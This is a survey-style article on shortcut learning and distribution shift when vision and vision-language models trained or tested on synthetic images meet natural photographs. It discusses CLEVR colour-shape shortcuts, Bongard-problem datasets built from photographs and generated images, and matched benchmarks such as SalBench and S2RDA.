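# Shortcut learning under distribution shift from synthetic images to natural photographs

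## Synthetic images, photographs, concepts and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve a task using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, instead of the property its designers intended it to use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Both matter when researchers train or test a computer-vision model on synthetic images, which no camera took, and then apply it to natural photographs, which are camera images of real scenes. A cue that worked in the synthetic images may be missing from the photographs or accompany a different answer there.

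Synthetic images are popular because their labels cost almost nothing. The program that draws or renders a scene already has a list of everything in it, whereas people have to label photographs by hand. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that paid workers spent about 20,000 hours just marking which kinds of object appear in each picture of MS-COCO, their collection of 328,000 everyday photographs.

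### Drawn, rendered and generated images

Drawn, rendered and generated images differ from photographs in different ways. A drawn image consists of lines and flat shapes. A rendered image is the output of graphics software that computes how a 3D scene would look from a chosen position. A generated image comes from an image model, usually in response to a written prompt.

| | Drawn | Rendered | Generated | Photograph |
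|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | None, or a flat fill | Materials from a library, often too clean | Close to photographic | Irregular, worn, dirty |
| Lighting | None | Computed from a few lamps | Plausible, with no physical scene behind it | Whatever the scene offered |
| Clutter | What the program places | What the program places | Depends on the prompt and the model | Common, with objects hiding one another |
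| Viewpoint | Flat, no depth | A virtual camera, often within a narrow range | Depends on the prompt and the model | Often awkward or partial |
| Variety | Combinations of a few shapes | Limited by the object library | Wide across prompts, often narrow within one | Open-ended |

Synthetic images offer less variety than photographs. NLVR, a dataset from 2017, paired sentences with simple synthetic pictures. The survey *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019) attributes NLVR's limited expressivity and semantic diversity to those pictures. The dataset's successor, NLVR2, uses photographs.

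The best-known rendered dataset is CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to test visual reasoning. It contains 100,000 images of simple solids, with questions about them. Each scene holds three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The software shifts the lamps and the camera slightly from image to image, keeps every object at least partly visible and leaves a margin between objects. These choices make the scenes easy to read, as intended, but unlike a kitchen or a street. The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) notes that CLEVR does not always reflect the difficulties of real images, such as lighting, diversity of objects and ambiguity. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) lists unrealistic materials, physically incorrect light and the placement of objects as faults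 of more elaborate renderings.

To the human eye, generated images nearly match photographs in texture and lighting. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted a mix of real portraits and the most convincing of several generated attempts. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People do better when the images are less selectively chosen. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults reached 85% accuracy on real portraits and generated copies of them, and the best model tested reached 92.8%. Generated images therefore still differ detectably from photographs, including in faint generator artefacts that a classifier can use as a cue.

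The larger differences between generated images and photographs are now in what the images show. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, note that current models often produce homogeneous images. For example, the architecture may hardly change across repeated requests for a house. Generated images can also get structure wrong, which makes them poor examples of the prompted concept even when the lighting is good. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) gives two-headed fish and faceless humans as examples.

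Photographs also differ from one another. When Lin and colleagues searched the web for "dog", they tended to get large dogs in the centre of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and found scenes with many other objects. MS-COCO photographs have 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet, a large photograph collection used to train many image classifiers. A photograph of one toy on a white table may resemble a CLEVR scene more than it resembles most MS-COCO photographs.

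### Concepts and the models that use them

A concept is a property, object or relation in an image that a person can name, such as "red", "pedestrian" or "triangle above circle". A concept detector is the part of a model that predicts concepts from pixels. For example, a network might predict from a picture of a bird whether its wings are black.

A concept bottleneck model bases its answer entirely on the output of such a detector. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)), where the detector g turns an image x into a list of k concept values and f computes the answer from that list. In their bird example, g estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f is a single linear layer that picks one of 200 species. A user can inspect the list, correct a wrong entry and see how the answer changes. On birds, the design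 was somewhat less accurate than a standard network. The best bottleneck model had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, although its error rate on individual concepts was only about 3%.

Koh and colleagues distinguish task accuracy, the share of right answers, from concept accuracy, the share of right entries in the list. They caution in a footnote that a detector that learned a spurious correlation can still score high on concept accuracy if the test images are skewed in the same way as the training images. Newer versions need no hand-made concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one method in which a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, supplies the values the detector learns from.

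A neuro-symbolic model applies explicit logical rules to the detector's output. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built one for CLEVR. One network lists the objects in the scene with their shape, size, colour, material and position. Another translates the question into a short program, so that "How many red things are there?" becomes an instruction to select the red objects and count them. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. However, the rules cannot correct errors in the list. Wrong concepts can also satisfy the rules and produce the right label, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

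A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model draw on those vectors. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, the top scorer in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, took a portrait with written instructions and returned a verdict, a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason. This design does not require the answer to pass through a list of concepts that a person could check.

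### Shortcuts

The current use of the word "shortcut" goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. The problem is older. Earlier names for it include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact reacting to the people around it. (CLEVR owes its name to the same horse.)

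Standard tests miss shortcuts because researchers randomly split a single dataset into training and test sets, so any regularity in the training set is also present in the test set. Geirhos and colleagues therefore classify decision rules by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule works only on the training images. A shortcut also works on new images from the same source but fails on images from a different source. The intended rule works on all three.

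Their demonstration uses drawn images. A small network was trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both location and shape predicted the label in every training image, so the training set gave no indication of which one the network was meant to learn.

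Colour can stand in for shape in the same way. If a model is trained to recognise cubes on a set of rendered solids in which every cube is red and every red object is a cube, a rule that looks only at colour gets a perfect score. Colour is also easier to compute from pixels than shape is. A model that uses this rule labels a red ball "cube". In terms of concepts, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but does not depend on the intended concept.

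The system of Yi and colleagues had a very similar problem. Johnson and colleagues had made two further versions of CLEVR. In version A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan; in version B the two shapes swap colours. Yi and colleagues trained their system on version A, where it answered 99.8% of questions correctly, but on version B its accuracy was 63.9%. The logical rules were sound. The whole fault lay in the detector, which Yi and colleagues found had learned to judge an object's shape by its colour. Further training on 1,000 images from version B alone raised accuracy on B to 98.9% but lowered it on A to 64.9%. When they instead gave the shape recogniser grey-scale images, the system reached 98.4% on version B without any training on that version.

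Photographs also contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because cows in the training photographs stood on grass. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 cues that mislead vision-language models. In one example, the model takes a person walking with ski poles to be skiing.

Some cues in photographs are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the ImageNet training photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting. The stronger they made this link, the worse the trained classifiers did on ordinary test photographs, and the better they did on those with the same link built in. Such links also occur naturally. For example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Moving from synthetic images to photographs therefore removes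 some cues and introduces others.

### Three kinds of shift

"The model does worse on photographs" can describe quite different events. Write c for the concepts in an image, x for its pixels and y for the label. If the label depends on the image only through its concepts, the probability of meeting a particular combination splits into three factors:

p(x, c, y) = p(c) · p(x | c) · p(y | c)

The factor p(c) is the probability of each combination of concepts, p(x | c) is the distribution of images given that combination, and p(y | c) is the distribution of labels given that combination. Any of these can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose the model was trained on red cubes and blue balls and has to answer "yes" whenever a scene contains a cube.

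In an appearance shift, the same concepts look different. The test images are photographs of red wooden blocks and blue rubber balls, in the same numbers as before. The detector may make mistakes because of wood grain or yellowish lamplight. But if it can recognise red, the colour rule still gives the right answers, so the test provides no information about the shortcut.

In a proportion shift, the same software and lamps produce images with the same look, but the concepts occur in different proportions, so red balls and blue cubes now appear. The colour rule fails on these images, while a rule based on shape still works. The change from version A to version B of CLEVR was a proportion shift.

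In a rule shift, "yes" comes to mean that the scene contains a ball. Even a perfect detector does not help, and the model needs new labels or a new rule.

The literature uses other names, some of them confusing. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a low-level shift, where the image changes but the concepts do not, from a concept-level shift, where the concepts change, for example when land replaces water behind a bird. The older term "concept shift", as used in *Shift Happens* (2021), refers to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, not to visual concepts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "synthetic" shifts to mean alterations to photographs, such as added noise or artificial fog. In its tests of 204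 classifiers, robustness to such alterations often carried over little or not at all to naturally occurring differences between photographs.

A move from synthetic images to photographs usually changes both the appearance of the images and the proportions of what they show, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. MS-COCO differs from CLEVR in its textures and light, and it also contains people, dogs and half-hidden chairs in combinations that no CLEVR scene has. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on pictures from the image generator Qwen recognised 97.9% of further pictures from that generator but only 9.9% of real photographs. The same network reached 73.0% on real photographs when it was trained on photographs instead. We cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from the look of the pictures and how much from their content.

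A remedy for a shift in layout may do nothing for a shift in appearance, and vice versa. In *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation*, Prakash, Debnath and colleagues (2020) tested the two shifts separately on CLEVR-style scenes. They scored a model by the share of true relations between objects, such as "cube left of sphere", that appeared among its 20 best guesses. When only the number and placement of objects differed between training and test images, the model scored 0.76. Matching the training layout more closely to the test images raised the score to 0.996, while a method that makes the model's internal features alike for both sets of images lowered it. When only colour and texture differed, the model scored 0.339. The feature method raised this to 0.938, and matching the layout made no significant difference. Both the training and test images were synthetic, so these results are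 weak evidence of the size of the gap to real photographs.

In a matched set, researchers make photographs and synthetic images that show the same concepts. If the concepts also occur in the same proportions and the labels follow the same rule, a drop in accuracy from synthetic images to photographs must come from appearance. But photographs matched to a biased training set have the same bias. If every cube is red and every ball is blue in the training set, photographs that repeat this pattern cannot reveal whether a model classifies the objects by colour. A test for this shortcut also needs red balls and blue cubes, in both image types.

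This section covers how researchers can match photographs to synthetic images closely enough for a fair comparison, and why the change of image type harms models that reason over concepts, even when their rules are correct. It also covers whether a shortcut that a model learned from synthetic images still affects its predictions on photographs.

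## Turning drawn concepts into photographs

One way to build a matched set is to start with concepts that exist as drawings and find photographs that show them. Researchers have done this one concept at a time for Bongard problems, picture puzzles from Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*. This produced a small set of photographs that follow the same rules as the drawings, and later a much larger set of generated images based on those photographs.

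### Bongard problems

A Bongard problem has six pictures on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver has to state the rule in words. In problem 31, each picture on the left contains one line and each on the right contains two. In problem 36, the triangle is above the circle in the pictures on the left and below it in those on the right.

The twelve pictures in a puzzle often fit more than one rule. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that someone who looks only at the left side of problem 31 might think the rule is about curves, or about objects in the centre of the picture. They have to compare the two sides to see that the number of lines matters. A solver can also find an unintended rule that sorts all twelve pictures correctly, so the puzzles are a natural place to look for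 shortcuts.

People find the puzzles hard too. In the 2025 paper *Bongard in Wonderland*, the average person solved about 47 of problems 2 to 100, and the five best solvers averaged about 63 (cited in Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026, *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*).

Later datasets kept the two-sided format but changed the pictures. The table combines overviews from *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) and *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026).

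| Dataset | Images | Example of a rule | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | Drawn by hand | Triangle above circle | 100, or 394 with later additions |
| Bongard-LOGO | Drawn by a program | Shapes are the same | 12,000 |
| Bongard HOI | Photographs | A person driving a car | About 53,000 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | Photographs from the web | The top of a snow-covered mountain | 1,010 |
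| Bongard-RWR | Photographs | Triangle above circle | 60 |
| Bongard-RWR+ | Generated | Arrows pointing in the same direction | 5,400 |
| Bongard-Forge100k | Simple objects placed by a program | More outline shapes than filled ones | 108,797 |

Bongard HOI (for "human-object interaction") and Bongard-OpenWorld contain photographs, but a model's scores on them are not validly comparable with its score on the drawings, because the concepts differ as well as the images. A model may do better on Bongard HOI because it handles photographs better, or because "driving a car" is an easier concept than "triangle above circle". A solver can often recognise "driving a car" from the objects in the picture, while "triangle above circle" depends on how two shapes are arranged. In the notation used earlier, both p(c) and p(x | c) have changed, and we cannot separate their effects using the scores.

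### From a drawn rule to twelve photographs

Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk built Bongard-RWR ("Real-World Representations") to keep the concepts fixed while the image type changes. Problem 36 illustrates their automatic procedure. The scenes described here are examples that do not come from the dataset.

1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2024, receives the drawn rule and writes ten real-world versions of it. Each version has one description for the left side and one for the right. A version of problem 36 might pair a pointed roof above a round window with a round clock above a pointed roof.
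2. A program sends each description to the stock-photo site Pexels and downloads 15 photographs for it. Ten versions with two sides each give at most 300 photographs per problem.
3. GPT-4o looks at each photograph and accepts or rejects it. The photograph has to show the concept of its own side and be distinguishable from the concept of the other. A house with a round window below the roof and a round clock above it should fail, because it fits both sides.
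4. The search stops once three versions have two accepted photographs on each side. Three times two gives the six pictures that a side needs.

The last step requires three versions to keep the answer from being trivial. If all six pictures on the left showed roofs and all six on the right showed clocks, a solver could answer "roofs and clocks" without noticing the arrangement.

Only 50 of the first 100 drawn problems made it through the automatic procedure. The researchers inspected these, discarded 14, and replaced photographs by hand in 24 others, leaving 12 unchanged. They then made 24 more problems entirely by hand, bringing the final set to 60. For 17 of the handmade problems, they devised the real-world version and picked the photographs. For the other seven, they built scenes and photographed them, including one of circles that do or do not lie on a straight line (problem 41).

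The procedure preserves a problem's rule but not everything else about the drawings. The drawn problem 3 contrasts outline figures with solid ones. In the photographs, both sides show a red coffee cup with a saucer, and the intended difference is the colour of the saucer's rim. A black outline on white paper is hard to miss, but the rim is a small part of a photograph that also contains a cup, so the concept is less prominent and has far more content competing with it.

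The researchers also used GPT-4o to help choose the photographs on which they later tested it. If anything, this should have helped GPT-4o, since the automatic filter kept photographs in which GPT-4o had already recognised the concept.

### Scores of the 2024 models

Małkiński and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, four commercial and four with freely available weights. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The table gives GPT-4o's scores. In the first task, the model sees the whole problem and names the rule. In the next two, it judges whether a proposed rule is right. In the last, it gets two new pictures, one from each side, and must assign both to the correct side for the answer to count.

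| Task for GPT-4o | Drawings | Bongard-RWR | Bongard HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the rule | 17% | 8% | 35% | 40% |
| Accept the right rule | 87% | 37% | 73% | 80% |
| Reject a wrong rule | 79% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Place two new pictures | 72% | 25% | 99% | 94% |

The 8% in the first row is 5 problems out of 60, and the other sets had 100 problems each. A panel of the four commercial models graded the answers, accepting an answer if at least two of the models did. The panel's grades matched the researchers' on 99 of a sample of 100 answers.

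Most of the commercial models did better when they first described each picture separately and then worked out the rule from the twelve descriptions. This method raised the best score to 21 of 100 on the drawings and 13 of 60 on Bongard-RWR. Asking the models to compare a left picture with a right one, as people tend to do, gave worse results than separate descriptions.

Thirty people, mostly university students and staff, solved an average of 39.2 of the 60 photographic problems (65%). The weakest participant solved 23, while all eight models together solved 22 across all seven prompting methods.

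### Is it the concepts or the images?

Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models' weak results on the drawings come from a general weakness in abstract reasoning, not from the image type. They argue that photographs of the same concepts did not help, as they should have if unfamiliar drawings were the problem.

Photographs alone do not make a hard concept easy to identify. Bongard-RWR, Bongard HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld all consist of photographs, but GPT-4o named 35% to 40% of the everyday rules and only 8% of the abstract ones.

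The image type still seems to have an effect, because the models did better on drawings than on photographs of the same concepts. GPT-4o named 17% of the rules from drawings and 8% from photographs, but those percentages cover different problems, since 40 of the 100 drawn problems have no photographic version. The researchers also compared the two forms of each problem, counting a form as solved if any model solved it with any method. The models solved 22 problems only as drawings and four only as photographs. Since they solved 22 photographic problems in total, they must have solved 40 of the 60 as drawings. If the image type made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

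Three of the four exceptions are easy to explain because the photographs differ from the drawings in more than image type. For example, the drawn figures in problem 98 stand on a hatched background, which the photographs lack. GPT-4 Turbo failed on the drawings but solved the photographic version, where it identified slices of pizza and triangular sails on one side and rectangular buildings and toast on the other. Models that failed only on the photographs usually did so because they chose a general theme that did not fit every picture. For problem 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that one side showed practical everyday objects and the other decorative ones, although the same kind of red cup appeared on both.

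The gap is wider when the model only has to judge whether a given rule fits the problem. GPT-4o accepted the correct rule for 87% of the drawn problems but only 37% of the photographic ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 84% to 17%. Both models also rejected nearly every wrong rule on the photographs, so they were mostly answering "no". A failure to work out abstract rules cannot explain this result, because the models were given the rule. They apparently either did not recognize the concept in the photographs or took the wording literally and, for example, did not count a slice of pizza as a triangle.

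A multiple-choice version of the task shows the same pattern, with one exception that has caused some confusion. Małkiński and colleagues write that photographs add to the difficulty, but the example they give points the other way. With 16 rules to choose from, InternVL2-8B, a small open model, picked the right one for 16% of the drawings and 25% of the photographic problems. The other four models they tested did better on drawings:

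| Right rule chosen from 16 | Drawings | Bongard-RWR |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 16% | 25% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 30% | 27% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 46% | 32% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 70% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 41% | 32% |

With sets of 60 and 100 problems, the nine-point lead for photographs in the first row could be due to chance, but the 32-point lead for drawings in the fourth row is too large for that. The general statement is therefore right, but the example is badly chosen. When there are only two or four rules to choose from, neither image type leads consistently.

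Even small changes to the same photographs affected scores, though they left the concept unchanged. When the researchers cropped the photographs to squares, which removed empty space between the pictures, InternVL2-8B placed both new pictures correctly in 29 problems instead of 16. Removing colour raised the score of another small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, from 1 problem to 16. But most of these scores were still at or below the level of guessing, and a score of 1 in 60 suggests trouble with the answer format or a tendency to put both pictures on the same side.

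Models may also have an advantage on the drawings because these have been in print since 1970 and could have appeared in training data, while the photographic problems were new. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for memorisation in later models by swapping the two sides of each drawn problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of held-out pictures correctly before the swap and 83.8% after it. The check is rather weak because the question stated the correct rule both times, so the results could not show whether the model had memorised the rules themselves.

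The evidence supports two separate effects. Abstract concepts are much harder for these models than everyday ones, even when both appear in photographs. Moving an abstract concept from a drawing to a photograph makes it even harder, partly because the photographs show it less clearly.

### Newer models

Scores on drawings rose quickly after 2024. In tests by Langenfeld and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the rule in 44 of the 99 problems numbered 2 to 100, three fewer than the average person. The researchers then added a second stage, in which the model proposes several rules and writes short programs that test a picture for each one, leaving some numbers unset, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated". An optimiser sets these numbers using the example pictures, and the system keeps the rule that sorts the pictures best. This raised the score to 51.

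The photographic problems remained difficult for open models released in 2025. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) asked five of them to assign new pictures to the two sides of each problem. The models scored 46% to 56% on Bongard-RWR, where guessing gives 50%, and 60% to 69% on Bongard HOI.

Wüst and colleagues also separated perception from reasoning. In their system, the vision-language model only lists the objects, properties and actions in each picture, and a search program then finds the logical rule over those lists that best separates the examples. In one problem about round objects, a model that answered directly proposed a rule about "abundance", while the same model with the search found the property "round". The search raised accuracy by 4 to 17 points on Bongard HOI. On Bongard-RWR, the change ranged from a loss of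 half a point to a gain of 7, and the best result was 58%. Since the search handles the logic, most of the remaining errors probably come from the model's lists. But the system also expresses spatial relations poorly, so it may miss a rule such as "triangle above circle" even when the lists are correct.

### Bongard-RWR+ and its generated images

Sixty problems are too few for fine comparisons, and making more by hand is slow. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk therefore used the photographs in Bongard-RWR as seeds for generated images. The images in the resulting dataset, Bongard-RWR+, look photographic but are all synthetic.

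The pipeline starts with a single photograph and the concept of its side. Pixtral-12B, a vision-language model, writes one prompt describing what to show and another describing what to avoid. For a photograph of legs in striped socks and the concept "vertical lines", the first prompt could be "socks with vertical lines" and the second "socks with horizontal lines". A language model then writes 15 variations that keep the concept and change the rest of the scene, and the image generator Flux.1-dev turns each variation into a picture.

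Two reviewers marked every picture as fitting the left side, the right side or neither. They agreed on 77.3% of the pictures and discussed the others. In the end they discarded 30.2%. The discard rate was 39% for rotation and 30% for counting, but only 14% for concepts such as "the figures are similar". Some of the discarded pictures show how hard it is to put a clean geometric rule into a realistic scene. For "four parts against five parts", the generator made a flower with six petals. For "one line against two", it made a road with one white line in front of the car and two yellow lines in the background.

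A program used the accepted pictures to assemble ten left sides and ten right sides for each concept, choosing pictures that looked as different from one another as possible. Pairing every left side with every right side gives 100 problems for each concept. Six of the 60 original problems had too few good pictures and were dropped, and the other 54 gave 5,400 problems. These are far from independent, since they contain only 4,157 different pictures and 54 rules. Having so many problems makes the score on each rule more precise but provides little evidence about performance on other rules.

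#### Did the reviewing matter?

Pawlonka and colleagues tested this by taking problems with two pictures per side and replacing one picture on each side with one that the reviewers had rejected. Four open models then had to choose the right rule from a list. Their accuracy, averaged over lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rules, fell by 3.9 to 8.6 points, with the largest drop for the strongest model, InternVL2.5 78B. The reviewers were evidently removing pictures that did not show the concept. Skipping the review would probably lower accuracy by less, because half the pictures in this test were rejects, compared with three in ten in the generator's raw output.

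#### Does colour matter?

The original problems are black and white, so colour should carry no information about most of the rules. When the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale, the four models chose the right rule about as often as before, and sometimes more often. LLaVA-Next gained 5 points when choosing between two rules. Colour was therefore not a shortcut to the right answer in this task, and it seems to have distracted the weaker models.

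#### Can generated images replace photographs?

The value of Bongard-RWR+ as a test of photographs depends on whether its generated pictures are as hard for models as real ones. The researchers built new problems with two or three pictures per side, one set from the real photographs and one from the generated pictures, and gave both sets to the same four models.

They report correlations above 0.99 between the two sets of scores, but each correlation is computed from only four points, the scores with 2, 4, 8 and 16 rules to choose from. Accuracy falls on any set of problems as the number of rules grows, so two quite different sets could also produce a correlation close to 1.

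The average gap between scores on real and generated images was between 1 and 7 points, depending on the model and the number of images. The gap was at most 10 points for 40 of the 54 rules. It was more than 20 points for seven rules, and the generated images were easier in all seven.

One likely reason is that the generator worked from a prompt written to show the concept, and reviewers then removed the unclear results. Variety may also have contributed, since the program chose generated pictures that differed as much as possible. In a separate analysis, InternVL2.5 78B picked the right rule for 62% of the most varied problems and 50% of the least varied. If most of the pictures for "vertical" are trees, "nature" and "green" fit them too. Generated pictures are thus a fair substitute for photographs when results are averaged over many rules, but a poor one for judging a particular rule.

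#### Results

InternVL2.5 78B answered 57% of the problems correctly when given 16 rules to choose from. Its accuracy was highest on shape, size and branching, at close to 75%, and fell below 50% on contour, rotation and angle. The two weakest of the four open models reached 19%.

The researchers also ran a smaller test with three commercial models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 82% on the same task. Even these models are older than those in use at the end of 2026, so current systems would probably score higher.

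### A classifier that knows no rules

In a harder task, the model must assign a single new picture to the left or right side without a list of rules to choose from. All four open models did no better than guessing, and a very simple method beat them.

The method, which Pawlonka and colleagues call a similarity classifier, uses a standard vision network to turn every picture into an embedding, a vector that places similar-looking pictures close together. It then measures the distance from the new picture to each of the six pictures on a side and keeps only the largest of the six distances. The new picture goes to the side where this largest distance is smaller. If e(t) is the embedding of the new picture and L₁ to L₆ and R₁ to R₆ are the pictures on the two sides, the classifier answers "left" when

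max ‖e(t) − e(Lᵢ)‖ < max ‖e(t) − e(Rᵢ)‖

It has no list of concepts and never forms a rule. The table gives its accuracy on the main set and on a version that has more varied pictures on each side but reuses them more often. In the paired task, the solver must correctly place two new pictures, one from each side.

| | Main set, one picture | Main set, pair | Varied set, one picture | Varied set, pair |
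|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity classifier | 52% | 54% | 59% | 68% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 50% | 39% | 55% | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 49% | 44% | 57% | 52% |
| LLaVA-Next 110B | 50% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 8B | 48% | 45% | 51% | 51% |

Pawlonka and colleagues attribute the result to using the largest distance. A Bongard rule has to hold for all six pictures on a side, so one picture very unlike the new one is evidence against that side. In their example, one side shows polygons and the other curved figures, and the new picture is an ice sculpture. A brick wall on the polygon side is further from the sculpture than any picture on the curved side, so the classifier correctly answers "curved". InternVL2.5 relied on local details, classified the sculpture as symmetric like the pictures on the left, and answered incorrectly.

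This explains how the method can work, but the margins need careful interpretation. On single pictures in the main set, the classifier is only two points above guessing, and it wins mainly because the open models score 50% or lower. Its larger lead on pairs is also due to how it handles them. It scores higher on pairs than on single pictures, which would be impossible if it judged the two pictures separately, so it must weigh them together and assign one to each side. The vision-language models could put both on the same side, and some did.

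The 59% on the varied set is more worrying for anyone who uses that set as a test, because it means overall visual similarity partly predicts the answer. This need not be a fault. As the ice sculpture shows, curved things look more like other curved things, so some of the similarity comes from the concept itself. But some could also come from how the pictures were made. All the pictures on one side derive from the same few photographs, and those on the other side derive from different ones. If several of the left-hand photographs happened to show buildings, many of the pictures derived from them will too, and a new building will look as if it belongs on the left whatever the rule is.

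A further experiment gives some support to this second explanation. The researchers made a version of the dataset in which the new pictures derive from photographs that supplied none of the twelve examples, then trained three small neural networks on embeddings of the same type. The networks scored between 47% and 49%, so they found no usable cue once the new pictures and the examples no longer shared source photographs. However, the networks may simply have been unable to learn the task, and the comparison did not include the similarity classifier.

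A score slightly above 50% is no evidence that a vision-language model has recognised a concept. Qwen2-VL scores 57% on the varied set, but the classifier, which has no concepts, scores 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65% on the main set is stronger evidence, since the classifier scores only 52% there. Gemini was right every time on "one figure against two" and in 93% of cases on "triangles against circles".

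The open models also did better when they described the pictures in words first. On the main set, Qwen2-VL reached 58% when it worked from written descriptions instead of the pictures. Counting rules gained most, because a description such as "two apples on a blanket" already contains the number. Performance could drop on rules about fine visual detail. For example, "shading thicker on the right side" was among the easiest rules from pictures but among the harder ones from descriptions.

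Designers who generate problems with a program can remove some surface cues in advance. Xu and colleagues generate their scenes from a list of objects, so their software can count what is on each side. It discards any problem in which a simple statistic unrelated to the rule, such as the number of objects, separates the two sides perfectly. For rules with two conditions, it also includes counterexamples that meet one condition and violate the other, so that neither condition is enough alone. Because the filter rejects only perfect separation, it lets through a cue that works for eleven of the twelve pictures. It also needs the list of objects, which photographs lack. For a photographic set, running a similarity classifier is an easy way to find out how well the problems can be solved without the concept.

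## Matching by labels, captions and generated copies

Bongard-RWR searched for photographs one drawn rule at a time and produced only 60 problems. Larger matched sets start from existing information, such as the labels of a photograph collection or a written description of each picture. Each method keeps part of the content fixed and lets the rest vary, so the difference in accuracy between synthetic images and photographs also includes the effect of the content that varied.

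### A comparison without matching

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can tell how one object in a picture differs from the others. Its benchmark, SalBench, has 2,514 synthetic pictures of simple shapes in a seven-by-seven grid, where one shape differs in colour, size or orientation. It also has 2,001 photographs of similar objects, where one differs from the rest.

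Most models gave an exactly right answer for fewer than 10% of the photographs. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from 2024, reached 93.6% on the synthetic pictures when the question gave the position of the odd shape. These scores are not directly comparable, because a guess is much more likely to be right on the synthetic pictures. Each of those has three possible answers, and exactly one is right, so a guess succeeds a third of the time. For the photographs, several of seven features can apply at once, and the model has to name the whole set, out of 127 possible sets.

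Qwen2-VL-72B itself named the exact set of features for 14.3% of the photographs when it had to find the odd object unaided, and for 39% after seeing a few solved examples. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct lists, rose only from 41.6 to 43.9. The examples apparently taught it how many features to list but did little to improve its ability to recognize them. Across the models, F1 scores on the photographs ranged from about 19 to 48.

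The mix of concepts also differs. More than 80% of the photographs contain an object of an odd colour, so a model that always answered "colour" would score an F1 of about 90 on that feature. Qwen2-VL-72B's scores of 93 to 96 are only slightly above that baseline. Its results on orientation are more likely to reflect a real loss. The model recognised an odd orientation in over 95% of the relevant grids, even when the rotation was small, but its F1 on orientation in photographs was between 9 and 24. However, the photographs contain other differences that compete with the rotated object, so the drop may not be caused by the switch to camera images itself.

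### Shared object categories

The simplest way to match two sets is to use the same category names. Tang and Jia, in *A New Benchmark*, did this in S2RDA, a benchmark for classifiers trained on rendered images and tested on photographs. They rendered 12,000 images per class from 3D models in the ShapeNet library. They randomized the lamp position, camera position, surface material and background, so a chair can have a moss surface.

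S2RDA has two parts. The first pairs renderings of 49 classes with 60,535 photographs from several collections, including ImageNet. The second pairs renderings of 39 classes with 41,735 photographs from MetaShift, which groups photographs by context, such as indoors or outdoors.

The two halves share only the name of the main object. A rendered image shows one object in front of an unrelated background, while a photograph may show several objects that belong together. The renderings are spread evenly over the classes, but a few classes have many photographs and most have few. In the terms used earlier, both the appearance of the images and the proportions of the concepts change.

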